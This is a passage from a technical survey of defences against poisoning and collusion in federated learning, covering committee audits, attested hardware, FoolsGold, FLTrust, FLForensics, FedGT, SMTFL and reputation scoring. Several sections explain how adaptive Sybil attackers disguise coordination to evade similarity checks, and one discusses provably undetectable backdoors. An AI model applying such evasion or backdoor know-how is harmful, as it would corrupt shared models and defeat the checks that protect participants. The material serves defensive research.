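### Replaying private training in a committee

Checking only a sample of the training takes much less computation than proving all of it. *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute on data split into shares so that none of them sees it. Each client locks a deposit and commits to its training examples. In every round it also commits to its gradient before anyone knows which clients a committee will audit. The committee repeats the training step for the selected clients on their secret-shared data and compares each result with what the client sent.

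The committee's arithmetic differs slightly from that of the client's graphics processor, so their results never match exactly. Su and colleagues therefore run honest training with both kinds of arithmetic beforehand, measure how far the results differ, and add a safety margin to set limits. A client fails the audit if its discrepancy exceeds these limits. In tests on three models, the method accepted every honest update and rejected every attack, including those by attackers who knew the limits and tried to stay within them. Those tests assumed that the committee audited every step.

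In a test on LeNet, a small image classifier, with five clients, auditing 1% of the steps took about 1/99 of the time of running everything inside the committee and about 1/625 of the time of a system based on zero-knowledge proofs. At that audit rate, a client that cheats in every round lasts about 100 rounds on average before failing an audit. A client that cheats in only 50 rounds has a 61% chance of never failing one.

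OPFL rejected label flipping, among other attacks, but Su and colleagues say that OPFL doesn't prevent data poisoning. The committee repeats the training with the labels that the client committed to, so it catches an attacker that commits to the right labels and trains on the wrong ones, but an attacker that commits to the wrong labels from the start passes every audit.

The evidence is also weaker than a zero-knowledge proof, which anyone can check. The committee publishes only whether the client passed, so an outsider has to trust that most committee members are honest.

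### Attested hardware

Special hardware can give similar assurances with much less overhead. A trusted execution environment is part of a computer that isolates a program and its data from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, that contains a hash of the program it is running. A client that has inspected the program can check that its hash matches the one in the attestation, then encrypt its data so that only that program can read it.

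Google uses attested hardware on its servers. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) sets out the design, and Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (2025) describes how the Gboard keyboard uses it to learn which new words people are typing. According to InfoQ (2025), phones encrypt their data under a policy that allows only approved computations. The program inside the hardware adds random noise before it picks out the common words, and a public ledger records the software and the cryptographic proofs so that outsiders can audit them. The hardware is AMD's SEV-SNP, according to slides from a 2026 USENIX conference.

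Google has since extended the approach. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Google Research, 2025) describes running a language model inside the hardware to answer questions about people's interactions with AI tools, such as whether the user is frustrated. Only combined statistics with added noise leave the hardware. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) combine the hardware with a new form of secure aggregation, which should make privacy depend less on the chip.

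These systems collect statistics, although Google Research says that the same framework applies to machine learning. They make the server accountable, not the clients. The ledger lets outsiders check which programs can process the data, but not whether a phone falsified the data it sent.

Hardware can also prevent equivocation. *TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) puts the trusted part in a computer's network card. The card gives each outgoing message a number that only increases and a code computed from a secret key, so the computer can't send two different messages under the same number. If a federated learning server had to broadcast each round's model through such a card as one numbered message, it should be unable to give one client an altered version. The researchers used the card to build four systems, including a version of PeerReview, and measured up to six times the throughput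 of versions based on trusted processors.

Attestation depends on the company that makes the chip. Anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can attest to whatever they like, and so can a manufacturer that certifies a fake chip. Giantsidi and colleagues assume that the manufacturer, the supply chain and the physical package are trustworthy. They attribute the hundreds of security bugs found in trusted execution environments to the amount of code inside, which they put at two million lines or more for Intel's TDX. Their card contains much less code, and they formally verified its protocols. The risk is greater when the client owns the hardware, because a malicious client has physical access to the chip and a reason to break it.

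Attested hardware could enforce a rule about labels. An approved program could label a client's images inside the protected environment and report only how many of the client's labels differ from its own. A client could also prove this number in zero knowledge by running a public digit reader on the images it committed to. In the digit example, either check would show that nearly all of each attacker's labels were wrong.

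But someone has to supply the program that checks whether labels are right. A program trained on data from ordinary hospitals would mark the referral centre's correct diagnoses as errors, and the attestation would still confirm that the program had run as approved.

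## Similarity between updates as evidence of collusion

In the digit example, proving that each client followed the training instructions doesn't expose the two attackers. But both use the same false labels, so their updates push the model in the same direction each round. Someone who compared all twelve clients' updates might notice that two supposedly unrelated clients keep sending similar ones.

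Researchers disagree about which updates are suspicious. Many defences flag updates that differ from the rest, on the assumption that, as *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* puts it, honest updates will typically line up with some reference model or pattern. FoolsGold, which Fung and colleagues designed with the digit example in mind, rests on the opposite assumption and flags updates that are too similar. It may therefore flag two honest hospitals with similar patients, while the other defences may flag an honest hospital with rare data.

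### Distance from the other clients

Multi-Krum is a well-known rule that distrusts outliers. The server first decides how many malicious clients, $f$, to expect among the $n$ in a round. It then gives client $i$'s update $g_i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $g_i$. The server discards the $f$ updates with the highest scores and averages the others.

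This makes sense when honest updates cluster together, which they don't in the digit example. With twelve clients and $f=2$, each client's score is the sum of the squared distances to its eight nearest neighbours. Suppose that any two updates are a squared distance of 1 apart, except that the two attackers' updates nearly coincide. An honest client then scores 8, while an attacker scores about 7, because the distance to the other attacker adds almost nothing. Multi-Krum would discard two honest clients and keep both attackers.

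Fung and colleagues also found in experiments that Multi-Krum removed honest clients when their updates varied more than the Sybils', even though the experimenters had configured it with the exact number of attackers.

### Distance from a trusted example

A server can also compare each update with one that it has reason to trust. In FLTrust, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe and test alongside 16 other defences, the server keeps a small clean dataset and computes its own update $g_0$ from it in each round. Client $i$'s trust score is

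$$S_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two updates. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The server rescales every update to the length of its own update, then averages them, weighted by their trust scores. Attackers can't defeat this defence by outnumbering the honest clients, because the reference update comes from the server.

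However, somebody has to supply the reference. Tertulino and colleagues point out that in healthcare the server would need representative clinical data, which hospitals form a federation to avoid handing over.

A balanced reference can also make nearly every honest client's updates appear harmful when each client holds a narrow slice of the data. Fung and colleagues tested a related method, RONI (Reject on Negative Influence), which rejects an update if it makes the model worse on trusted examples. They used ten honest clients with one digit each, five attackers and 10,000 test images covering all the digits. Every client except the honest holder of the 1s scored negative in every round, so RONI would have rejected nine honest clients along with the five attackers.

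### How FoolsGold sets the weights

FoolsGold needs neither a reference dataset nor an estimate of the number of attackers. In each round, the server does the following:

1. **Sum the histories.** It adds up all of client $i$'s updates so far to get $H_i$. Two attackers' updates can differ in any one round because they draw different images, but much of that randomness cancels over many rounds.
2. **Compare directions.** It computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between $H_i$ and $H_j$ for every pair, emphasising the parameters that most affect the model's answers. It ignores length, which a client can change easily. Changing direction makes an attack less effective.
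3. **Pardon.** Let $v_i$ be client $i$'s highest similarity to any other client. If $v_j$ is greater than $v_i$, the server multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$. This protects an honest client that happens to resemble an attacker, provided that the attacker resembles somebody else even more.
4. **Rescale.** It sets $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$ and divides every $\alpha_i$ by the largest one, so that at least one client keeps its full weight.
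5. **Apply the logit function.** It replaces $\alpha_i$ with

$$\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$

and changes any result below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. With the setting $\kappa = 1$, values below about 0.38 become 0 and values above about 0.62 become 1.

The server multiplies each update by the client's final weight before adding it to the model.

To illustrate FoolsGold's arithmetic with made-up numbers, suppose the two attackers' histories have a similarity of 0.95 and every other pair has a similarity of 0.10.

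| | Highest similarity | 1 minus that | After rescaling | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each attacker | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Each honest client | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

The logit step matters most when there are many attackers. Without it, each attacker would keep a weight of 0.056, and 990 attackers together would have 55 times the weight of one honest client.

Pardoning does not change this table, but it could help the honest client that holds the 7s. Suppose that client's similarity to each attacker were 0.70, perhaps because all three push the model towards answering "7". Its final weight would be 0 without pardoning. Pardoning reduces the similarity to 0.52, which raises the weight to about 0.65.

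FoolsGold does not stop a lone attacker whose similarity to every other client is 0.10, because that attacker keeps a weight of 1. Two honest hospitals with nearly identical patients might have a similarity of 0.95, and both their weights would then fall to 0. Pardoning would not help them, because their similarity scores are equal.

These two failures can also happen together. When two honest clients hold nearly the same images of 1s and only one attacker mislabels 1s, plain averaging should withstand the attack because the honest clients outweigh the attacker. But if the honest clients' updates have a similarity of 0.95, FoolsGold excludes both clients and leaves the attacker as the model's only source of 1s.

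### The 2018 experiments

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on handwritten digits, photographs of faces, Amazon reviews and KDDCup, a set of network-traffic records. Each class in a dataset belonged to a single honest client, so the number of honest clients ranged from 10 to 50. Most runs used a simplified version that compared only the current round's updates, without the summed histories or the emphasis on important parameters. Fung and colleagues tested those features separately.

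FoolsGold did best against large groups. It stopped an attack by 990 Sybils on a system with 10 honest clients. In tests of five attackers on every combination of true and false digit, no attack succeeded on more than 2% of the targeted images. FoolsGold also kept the attack rate below 1% on digits and faces when honest clients had overlapping data, including when each held a uniform mix of all the classes. This gives some reassurance about honest clients whose updates are similar, although an attack rate doesn't show how much weight each honest client kept.

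FoolsGold performed worst against attacks by a single client. In one test on KDDCup, it wrongly penalised an honest client for colluding with the attacker, and the model got worse at recognising that client's data. In another test, one client tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model read marked digits as 7s. The backdoor failed, but overall accuracy fell below 80% because the model rarely predicted 7. The defence would have looked completely successful if judged only by the attack's success rate.

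They suggest combining FoolsGold with a method that catches lone attackers. With Multi-Krum configured for one attacker, the combination stopped a lone attacker and five Sybils at once, which neither method managed alone. But Multi-Krum still discards an update in every round, and when clients' data differ as much as they do here, that update may well come from an honest client.

Comparing updates in this way assumes an honest server that can see every client's updates, which rules out secure aggregation. Each class must also appear in at least one honest client's data. If no client has correctly labelled examples of the digit 1, comparing updates cannot teach the model to recognise it.

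### What later tests found

Tertulino and colleagues tested FoolsGold with ten simulated hospitals, using a metric on which random guessing scores 0.5. With no attackers, FoolsGold scored 0.889, slightly better than plain averaging, so any similarity among the honest hospitals' updates did no visible damage. It scored 0.892 against ten Sybils that reversed the labels on real records. Krum, which keeps only the update with the lowest distance score, fell to 0.113 in that test.

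Attackers who know that a server checks for similarity can disguise their coordination. When five Sybils did so, FoolsGold reduced the honest hospitals' weight instead, because their updates resembled one another more than the Sybils' updates did. By round 26 the Sybils had all the weight, and when training ended at round 50 the score was 0.464. Krum scored 0.897 against ten Sybils of this kind but failed against ten that sent identical updates. An attacker who knows which rule the server uses can therefore choose updates that the rule will accept.

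This may be a little unfair to FoolsGold, since the version tested left out the emphasis on important parameters, which is meant to resist some informed attacks. Fung and colleagues had already acknowledged that an informed attacker with enough Sybils could defeat the full version. In one of their tests, though, the attacker needed at least ten Sybils for every honest client opposing it, so the defence at least made the attack harder.

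Zhang and colleagues ran seven data-poisoning attacks on handwritten digits, both when clients had similar data and when their mix of digits differed. The table averages their results over two training algorithms.

| | Attack success, similar data | Attack success, differing data | Accuracy, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 84% | 69% | 89% |
| Multi-Krum | 15% | 50% | 88% |
| FoolsGold | 67% | 29% | 44% |
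| FLTrust | 21% | 17% | 91% |

Multi-Krum gets much worse when honest clients differ, and FoolsGold appears to get better, as their opposite assumptions would predict. But FoolsGold's 29% is weak evidence of improvement, because its model gets more than half of ordinary digits wrong and may not have learned the attacker's rule properly either. Zhang and colleagues blame settings that depend too much on the dataset.

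FLTrust performs best, partly because its server had data from the same distribution as the clients' data. *KeTS* (2025) argues that FLTrust becomes vulnerable when the two diverge. *Two Heads Are Better than One* (2025), which tested FLTrust against backdoors, offers some support for this. On short texts labelled by sentiment, one attack succeeded 3% of the time when clients had similar data, and between 17% and 74% of the time across five kinds of uneven data. On small photographs, the same attack never succeeded more than about 15% of the time, so the problem varies a good deal between tasks.

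None of these methods reliably separates a malicious client from an unusual one. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* warns that outlier removal can flag honest clients when clients' data differ strongly, and recommends cautious thresholds. Such thresholds protect an honest hospital with rare data but also let more attackers through.

### From resemblance to guilt

FoolsGold outputs a weight, which is enough for a defence but not for an accusation. A high similarity score shows that two clients pushed the model in nearly the same direction, but there could be several innocent explanations. Two hospitals may share patients, belong to the same chain or have bought records from the same supplier. Even if one party does control both clients, the score doesn't show that their updates were harmful, because two clients that label 1s correctly can send updates as similar as those from two clients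 that mislabel them.

Coincidental similarity becomes more likely as more pairs of clients are compared, and the number of pairs rises from 66 with twelve clients to 4,950 with a hundred. If one honest pair in a thousand were similar enough to raise an alarm, a hundred honest clients would produce about five false alarms. If there were also one colluding pair, it would be one of about six pairs flagged, and an investigator who treated each alarm as proof would be wrong about most of them.

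In PeerReview's terms, similarity can make a client suspected but not exposed. It is a good reason to ask two clients where their data came from, or to let an auditor inspect the datasets they committed to. Reducing their influence for a few rounds while they are investigated also seems reasonable, but taking a large deposit on this evidence alone does not.

Even a temporary cut in weight harms a client with rare data. A weight of 0 amounts to exclusion, and FoolsGold has no mechanism for telling the client why it lost its influence or for letting it reply.

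### Letting anyone recompute the score

A server that calculates these weights in private could report a false high similarity to remove one client, or a false low one to protect another. If every client signed its updates and the server published them, anyone could add up each client's past updates and repeat the calculation. The participants would also have to agree on $\kappa$, which parameters to compare and how to round the results. The server could then no longer fake a score, but a correct score could still lead to the wrong conclusion.

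The loss of privacy would be severe. In the digit classifier, the weight connecting a pixel to the answer "3" changes in proportion to how bright that pixel is in the training images. If a client holds only 3s, its summed updates to those weights therefore form a blurred picture of its handwriting samples. Updates to larger models are harder to read, but *SHERPA*, by Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues, lists attacks that use them to infer whether somebody's record was in the training data, detect private traits or reconstruct the data. Summing the updates over many rounds, as FoolsGold does, may make the client's data easier to see.

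Publishing updates would also create a new way to frame someone. Fung and colleagues assume that attackers can't see any single honest client's updates. If they could, an attacker might copy an honest client's updates until the two clients looked like accomplices. Signed, dated records would help the victim if they showed that its updates always came first.

Similarity scores can be computed without publishing the updates in full. If a ledger holds only digests of the updates, as in TBFL, an auditor who receives the updates can check them against the digests and compute the scores, but outsiders have to trust the auditor. A committee could instead compute the scores on secret-shared updates, much as OPFL's committee repeats training steps, and publish only the scores. Outsiders would then have to trust that most of the committee was honest.

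Removing poisoned updates can also protect privacy, because poisoning can help an attacker extract private data. In a test by Sandeepa and colleagues, clients trained a model to tell men from women in photographs, while attackers tried to detect when other clients were training on pictures of people with black hair. By poisoning the model, the attackers succeeded 85.2% of the time. When the server removed the poisoners' updates, the attackers' success rate fell to 31.6%, worse than guessing.

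### Similarity without a server

*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) adapts FoolsGold to a network with no server. Each node trains a model, sends it to its neighbours and averages the models it receives from them. No single party controls the similarity scores, but each node sees only some of the updates. An attacker can therefore spread its Sybils around the network so that an honest node has few of them to compare.

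SybilWall combines similarity scoring like FoolsGold's with gossip, in which nodes pass information through the network at random. In tests on four datasets, it was the only method compared that kept its accuracy consistent across a range of attacks. Attackers did better with fewer Sybils, a weakness SybilWall shares with FoolsGold.

Spreading the work also makes it more manageable, because each SybilWall node compares far fewer models than a single server would. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of clients, so a server comparing 10,000 clients would have to compute about 50 million similarities.

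Each node can check its neighbours, but these checks do not give the whole network a shared verdict. Two honest nodes with different neighbours may score the same client differently. Participants also give up some privacy, since their neighbours see models that would go only to the server in ordinary federated learning.

### Comparing what the models look for

Sandeepa and colleagues object that two models can have very different parameters and still give the same answers, or have nearly the same parameters and give different ones. Their system, SHERPA, compares the features that each client's model relies on, using SHAP to estimate how much each pixel of a sample image counts for or against each possible answer. The server makes a map of these estimates for each digit and each client, then groups similar maps together. If a client's map for "7" is grouped with other clients' maps for "1",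 the client may have swapped the labels.

The maps are useful as evidence because people can look at them. A server could show an accused client which strokes its model treats as signs of a 7, and these are easier to discuss than a similarity score of 0.95.

In a comparison on handwritten digits with 30% of the clients poisoned, SHERPA found every attacker and falsely accused no one, while FoolsGold found only 20% of the attackers. The attackers appear to have labelled their images at random, so they lacked the common goal that FoolsGold looks for. SHERPA was less accurate on two sets of network-traffic records, where it wrongly flagged 24.4% and 16.4% of the honest clients, far too many for a system that punishes people.

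The maps can also reveal a disagreement without showing who is right. The published pseudocode marks every client in a group that contains maps for two different answers. If three of ten clients swap 1s and 7s, all ten have maps in both of the mixed groups, so the honest clients receive as many marks as the attackers. The server could go by the majority, but in the digit example two of the three clients with images of 1s are lying. Clients that hold only one digit might also produce strange maps for the other nine because they have never trained on them.

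Some backdoors may be impossible to find by inspecting a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody with realistic computing power can find it by testing the model's answers. For certain kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. Both results rest on standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions.

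The proofs of undetectable backdoors apply to a trainer who controls the whole model, such as a company hired to build it. A federated client controls only its own updates, which the server mixes with everyone else's, and the proofs don't show that a client could plant such a backdoor through that averaging. A dishonest server is closer to that trainer because it decides what the final model contains. If the server substitutes another model and claims it is the average of the updates, recomputing the average from signed records could expose the substitution even when no test of the finished model would.

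## Tracing a harmful model back to its contributors

An investigator can also work backward from an error in the finished model. Once somebody finds an image of a 1 that the model classifies as a 7, the server can look for the clients whose updates caused the error. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents FLForensics, which does this with updates saved during training. Other methods use only sums of updates over groups of clients, which protects privacy better but makes it harder to tell who is responsible.

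### Scoring each client's influence

FLForensics requires the server to store the shared model and every client's update from some rounds, by default one in ten. In the digit example, the stored updates take up about 110 megabytes.

The investigator supplies the misread input $x$ and the wrong answer $y$. The loss $\ell(x,y;w)$ is high when the model $w$ is unlikely to give that answer, and poisoning lowers it. For each stored round $t$, the server computes the gradient of this loss, which points in the direction that raises it fastest. It then measures how far client $i$'s update $g_{i,t}$ points the other way, and adds up the results:

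$$s_i = -\sum_t \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x,y;w_t) \cdot g_{i,t}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the step size in round $t$. A client's score is positive if the client made the wrong answer more likely and negative if it made that answer less likely.

The attackers in the digit example should score high, but so should the honest client that holds the 7s, because it teaches the model to answer "7" to everything. The server therefore computes a second score, $s'_i$, replacing $x$ with an image of random noise and keeping the answer "7". The client that holds the 7s also pushes the model towards "7" on noise, while an attacker that mislabels a few images among many ordinary ones has much less effect on noise.

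The server then does the following:

1. It groups clients with similar pairs of scores, using a clustering algorithm that doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance.
2. It keeps the groups whose average $s$ is positive.
3. It computes the ratio of $s'$ to $s$ for each of these groups, and for all of them pooled together.
4. It flags every group whose ratio is no higher than the pooled one.

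With made-up numbers, the scores might be:

| | $s$, on the misread 1 | $s'$, on noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attacker | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Honest holder of the 7s | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |

The pooled ratio is 11/26, or 0.42, so the server flags the attackers and clears the holder of the 7s.

The pooled ratio is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group's ratio is always at or below it. If the attackers had never joined, the holder of the 7s would be the only group. Its ratio would equal the pooled one, and the server would flag it for an ordinary mistake by the model. Jia and colleagues offer a separate check for whether an error came from an attack. It correctly classified 48 of 50 attacked inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary errors.

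The published rule has another problem with clients that fit into no group. The server compares their individual ratios with the pooled one, but doesn't first check that $s$ is positive. If the honest holder of the 1s had scores of −10 and −2, its ratio would be 0.2, and the server would flag it for an error that the client had tried to correct throughout training. Requiring a positive score would fix this.

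### What the theorems assume and what the tests found

Jia and colleagues prove that an attacker's $s$ is at least as high as that of any honest client with few examples of the wrong label, and that an attacker's $s'-s$ is no larger than any honest client's. The proofs assume that every client takes part in every stored round, the loss changes linearly with the update, and the second input is a real example of the label rather than noise.

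They also assume that, in every stored round, a malicious update favours the wrong answer on $x$ at least as much as any honest update does, and favours the correct answer on the second input no more than any honest update does. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the result follows almost directly from adding up the rounds. The theorems rank the clients but don't guarantee a gap that the clustering could find. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may fail in practice, and they rely on experiments for those cases.

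The experiments tested FLForensics against three attacks on each of five datasets, mostly with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. It classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations. At worst, it missed 12.5% of the attackers (one of eight) and flagged 3.8% of the honest clients (three of 80). Without the second score, the method flagged nine or ten of the 80 honest clients on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

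FLForensics did worst when the attackers' trigger was too small to have any effect. It missed all 20 attackers and flagged ten honest clients. Jia and colleagues argue that attackers face a dilemma because they can escape detection only by weakening the attack. That is a good argument for the method as a defence, but it does not help honest clients who are wrongly flagged. A weakened attack can also still do damage. When attackers poisoned each round with a probability of one half, two of the 20 escaped and the attack still succeeded on 54.5% of the targeted inputs.

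The digit example would be harder than any of these tests. Jia and colleagues measure how unevenly data are distributed among clients on a scale where 0.1 is an even mix and 1.0 would give each client a single digit. Their tests stopped at 0.7, where the method missed 15% of the attackers but flagged no honest clients. The attackers in the digit example also train only on images labelled 7, so they too would push the model towards "7" on noise, and their ratio would be closer to that of the honest client with the 7s. The method might still separate the attackers from that client, since the attackers' updates should have the strongest effect on images of 1s.

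### How an accused client could reply

An outside auditor could repeat the analysis with the stored models and updates, both inputs, and the settings. FLForensics assumes that nobody has compromised the server, but signed logs would let the auditor check that the updates were genuine. The noise image should come from a public random seed, because otherwise the server's operator could try many images and keep one that incriminated a particular client. The auditor would have to see every client's updates, which rules out full secure aggregation.

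An accused client could object to what went into its score even if the arithmetic is correct. The score treats each update as if it were the only one applied in that round, and in the experiments Jia and colleagues also scaled every update to the same length. A client whose actual updates were tiny could fairly say that its score overstates its effect on the model.

An accused client could also object that the accuser chose the input. Someone with access to the stored updates could search for a misclassified image on which a particular client happened to have the most influence. Jia and colleagues leave such crafted inputs to future work.

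Someone must also establish that the model made an error. When the digit example had only one attacker, the model still read most 1s correctly. The attacker could submit one of those images, claim that it was a 7 misread as a 1, and ask who was responsible. The client with the most influence on that answer would probably be the honest holder of the 1s. People can settle this dispute by looking at the image, but they may not be able to settle one over a scan that two hospitals diagnose differently.

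### Testing groups instead of clients

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) looks for attackers without reading individual updates. It adapts group testing, which finds a few infected people by testing pooled samples. The server puts clients into overlapping groups and uses secure aggregation to learn only the sum of each group's updates. It tests the model each group would produce, then works out which clients, if malicious, would best explain the results.

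Suppose seven clients form three groups of four:

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, D, E, G |
| 2 | B, D, F, G |
| 3 | C, E, F, G |

Every client belongs to a different combination of groups. If E is the only attacker, groups 1 and 3 fail and group 2 passes. Group 2's pass clears its members, B, D, F and G. A alone would explain only group 1's failure, and C alone only group 3's, so if there is just one attacker, it must be E.

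But if A and C are both attackers, the same two groups fail. A server that chooses the explanation with the fewest attackers would then wrongly blame E. Two attackers who knew the groups and could choose their places in them could frame E.

The server can add and subtract the three sums, but no result combines fewer than four clients' updates. This holds only for these sums. If the server removed E and then collected a sum of the same updates from the other six clients, it could subtract group 2's sum and be left with the sum of A's and C's updates.

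Larger groups hide each client better but are more likely to contain an attacker, and if every group fails its test, FedGT flags every client. Xhemrishi and colleagues limit the chance that attackers contaminate every group to 20%, which determines how many attackers each arrangement of groups can handle.

| Arrangement | Fewest clients in any sum the server can derive | Attackers it can handle |
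|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated learning | 1 | Not limited by grouping |
| 15 clients in 8 groups of 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 30 clients in 12 groups of 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Full secure aggregation | All | None |

They tested the two middle arrangements but never varied the group size for a fixed number of clients, so the results don't show how much each extra member reduces accuracy. With 15 clients, the testing round took about twice as much communication as an ordinary round of secure aggregation, and they ran it only once.

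One version of FedGT flags only as many clients as it estimates to be malicious, and another is tuned to miss fewer attackers. When five of the 15 clients labelled horses as deer, the undefended model made that mistake on nearly 40% of horses. The first version cut this to 18.3% and the second to 5.3%.

Both versions misjudged many clients. The error scores that Xhemrishi and colleagues report for targeted attacks imply that the cautious version was wrong about 16% to 18% of clients, counting both missed attackers and false alarms. The aggressive version was wrong about 21% on handwritten digits and 40% on photographs of skin lesions, where clients' data differed most. That 40% is six of the 15 clients, which is far too many if a flag leads to punishment.

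The method also needs a trustworthy test. In these experiments, the server held 100 labelled images and used them to measure how well each group's model recognised the attacked class. The handwritten-digit experiment used the same attack as the digit example, but every client had a random mix of digits. If each client held only one digit, a group without the honest client that held the 1s would do badly on 1s even if all its members were honest.

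Group tests give outsiders a better record than FLForensics does, since an auditor could repeat them from the group sums without seeing any individual update. But Xhemrishi and colleagues assume that attackers poison their data before training and don't adapt. An attacker who could switch to clean data for the one testing round would pass the test.

### Judging groups by the model's accuracy

*SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also judges clients in groups, but it reshuffles the groups every round. Each group has three clients. One member splits its update into two random-looking pieces to mask the others' updates, and the group sends the server a combined update. If the shared model's accuracy then falls by more than a set amount, all three members lose a point. If it rises by more than that amount, they should all gain one (the published formula subtracts a point here too, apparently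 by mistake). The server expels a client whose total falls too low.

Reshuffling the groups gives honest clients a chance to recover lost points. In the main tests, about a quarter of the 150 clients were malicious, so an honest client shared its group with at least one attacker about 44% of the time. If one attacker were enough to spoil a group, an honest client would gain an average of 0.13 points a round, while an attacker would lose one point. With 45% malicious clients, honest clients would also lose points on average, but more slowly than attackers.

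At the threshold Zhao and colleagues preferred, SMTFL found every attacker on all four datasets and wrongly expelled 0% to 4.4% of the honest clients. At the threshold that expelled clients soonest, it wrongly expelled up to 10.6%. These attackers sent bad updates in every round, which makes them easier to catch than occasional attackers. False alarms also rose when clients' data were very uneven.

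Zhao and colleagues describe the system as needing no trusted participants, but they assume that the server combines updates correctly and returns the right model. The server also has to measure the model's accuracy honestly, and the paper doesn't specify whose data it uses for this. A dishonest server could get any client expelled by reporting low accuracy for that client's groups.

After a client is expelled, the server removes that client's past updates from the model. To read them, the server needs key shares from a set number of the other clients (90 in the tests), so it cannot open stored updates alone. But an honest client expelled by mistake also loses the privacy of its past updates.

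### Tracing a leaked model

A client can also do harm by passing the finished model to outsiders. Its updates may be honest, so measuring their influence would not identify it as the leaker. Yu, Hong and colleagues trace leaks by giving each client a slightly different copy of the model (*Who Leaked the Model?*, 2023).

Before sending each client a copy of the model, the server trains that copy to respond to a set of special images with a key unique to the client. This mark works much like a backdoor, and the clients don't know about it. To examine a leaked model, the server replaces its last layer with a secret decoder and tries every client's images. The client whose key appears most reliably is the one whose copy leaked. This test requires access to the model's inner layers, so the server can't identify the client by sending inputs to a website that runs the model.

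This method identified the right client every time in tests with up to 600 clients. It still did so after leakers retrained their copies, deleted some of the parameters, or trained a new model to imitate the leaked one. Adding enough random noise removed the mark, but also reduced the model's accuracy to chance level. The marks lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points in the main tests.

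The server plants the mark and holds every marked copy, so it could easily frame a client by leaking that client's copy or putting the client's mark into another model. Either would look exactly like a leak by the client. Yu and colleagues study dishonest clients and do not address this problem. An outsider could rely on a mark only if the server could recognise it but not produce it. Even then, the mark would identify only the copy, which an intruder might have stolen.

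Marked copies also interfere with hash comparison, which clients can use to catch a server that sends them different models. With marking, even an honest server sends each client a different model, so the participants would need a way to check that the copies differ only in their marks.

### Influence and intent

A client can cause a fault without meaning to. In the tests on skin lesions, FedGT sometimes flagged honest clients with very unusual data, and the model then did better than when the experimenters removed exactly the clients they had made malicious. The flagged clients were bad for the model, but "malicious" was the wrong word for them. Xhemrishi and colleagues use that word for any compromised client, including one whose hardware has failed.

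The referral centre with rare data could have the same problem with FLForensics. Suppose the other hospitals report a scan that they think the model wrongly assigns to the rare disease, and the centre's updates contributed most to that answer. If rare cases are a small part of the centre's data, its updates would have little effect on the model's output for random noise, so its scores for the scan and the noise would resemble an attacker's. The finding that the centre influenced the answer would be true, but the centre's diagnosis might also be correct.

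A client's influence on the model may be enough to justify repairing it by leaving out that client's updates, whatever the client intended. In one test, Jia and colleagues retrained the model without the clients that FLForensics had flagged, and the attack's success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%.

Punishing a client requires evidence of how its bad updates came about. If an auditor opened a client's committed dataset and found the same small mark pasted onto thousands of relabelled pictures, it would be hard to think of an innocent explanation. The digit attackers' data would be more ambiguous, because a program that confused the codes for 1 and 7 could produce the same labels. Two clients that had installed that program would send updates just as harmful as the attackers', and just as similar to each other.

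## Reputation: judging clients by their record

A server can't tell from one bad round whether a client is malicious or just has faulty software, but most clients take part in many rounds, and the server can count each client's bad ones. A reputation is a score based on a client's past conduct, which the server uses to decide how much to rely on that client in future.

Anyone designing a reputation system has to decide what counts as evidence, how much each piece changes a client's score, what score newcomers start with, and how to use the scores. If newcomers start with full trust, for instance, an offender can regain it by rejoining under a new name.

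### FLARE's three scores

*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) combines three scores, all of which the server calculates. The consistency score uses cosine similarity to compare a client's update with the average of its own earlier ones. The anomaly score is 1 if the update is within a set distance of the average of that round's updates, and it shrinks quickly beyond that distance. The timing score rewards clients that take part often and respond after similar delays.

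The server adds up these scores with weights that change every round. It gives more weight to whichever score best separates the clients already classed as trustworthy from those already classed as suspicious. This helps if the early classifications were right, but it could reinforce an early mistake.

The server then compares the total $R$ with a moving threshold:

$$\Theta = 0.5 + 0.4\,c - 0.5\,a$$

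Here $c$ measures how settled the model is and $a$ is the share of clients that look suspicious. A client whose reputation $R$ is at or above $\Theta$ keeps its full weight, one between $\Theta/2$ and $\Theta$ gets a weight of $R/\Theta$, and one below $\Theta/2$ gets none.

Suppose a client behaves the same way throughout training and its score stays at 0.4. At the start, when $c$ and $a$ are both 0, the threshold is 0.5 and the client has a weight of 0.8. If $c$ later reaches 1, the threshold rises to 0.9 and the server excludes the client. If a fifth of the clients then come under suspicion, the threshold drops to 0.8 and the server readmits the client with a weight of 0.5.

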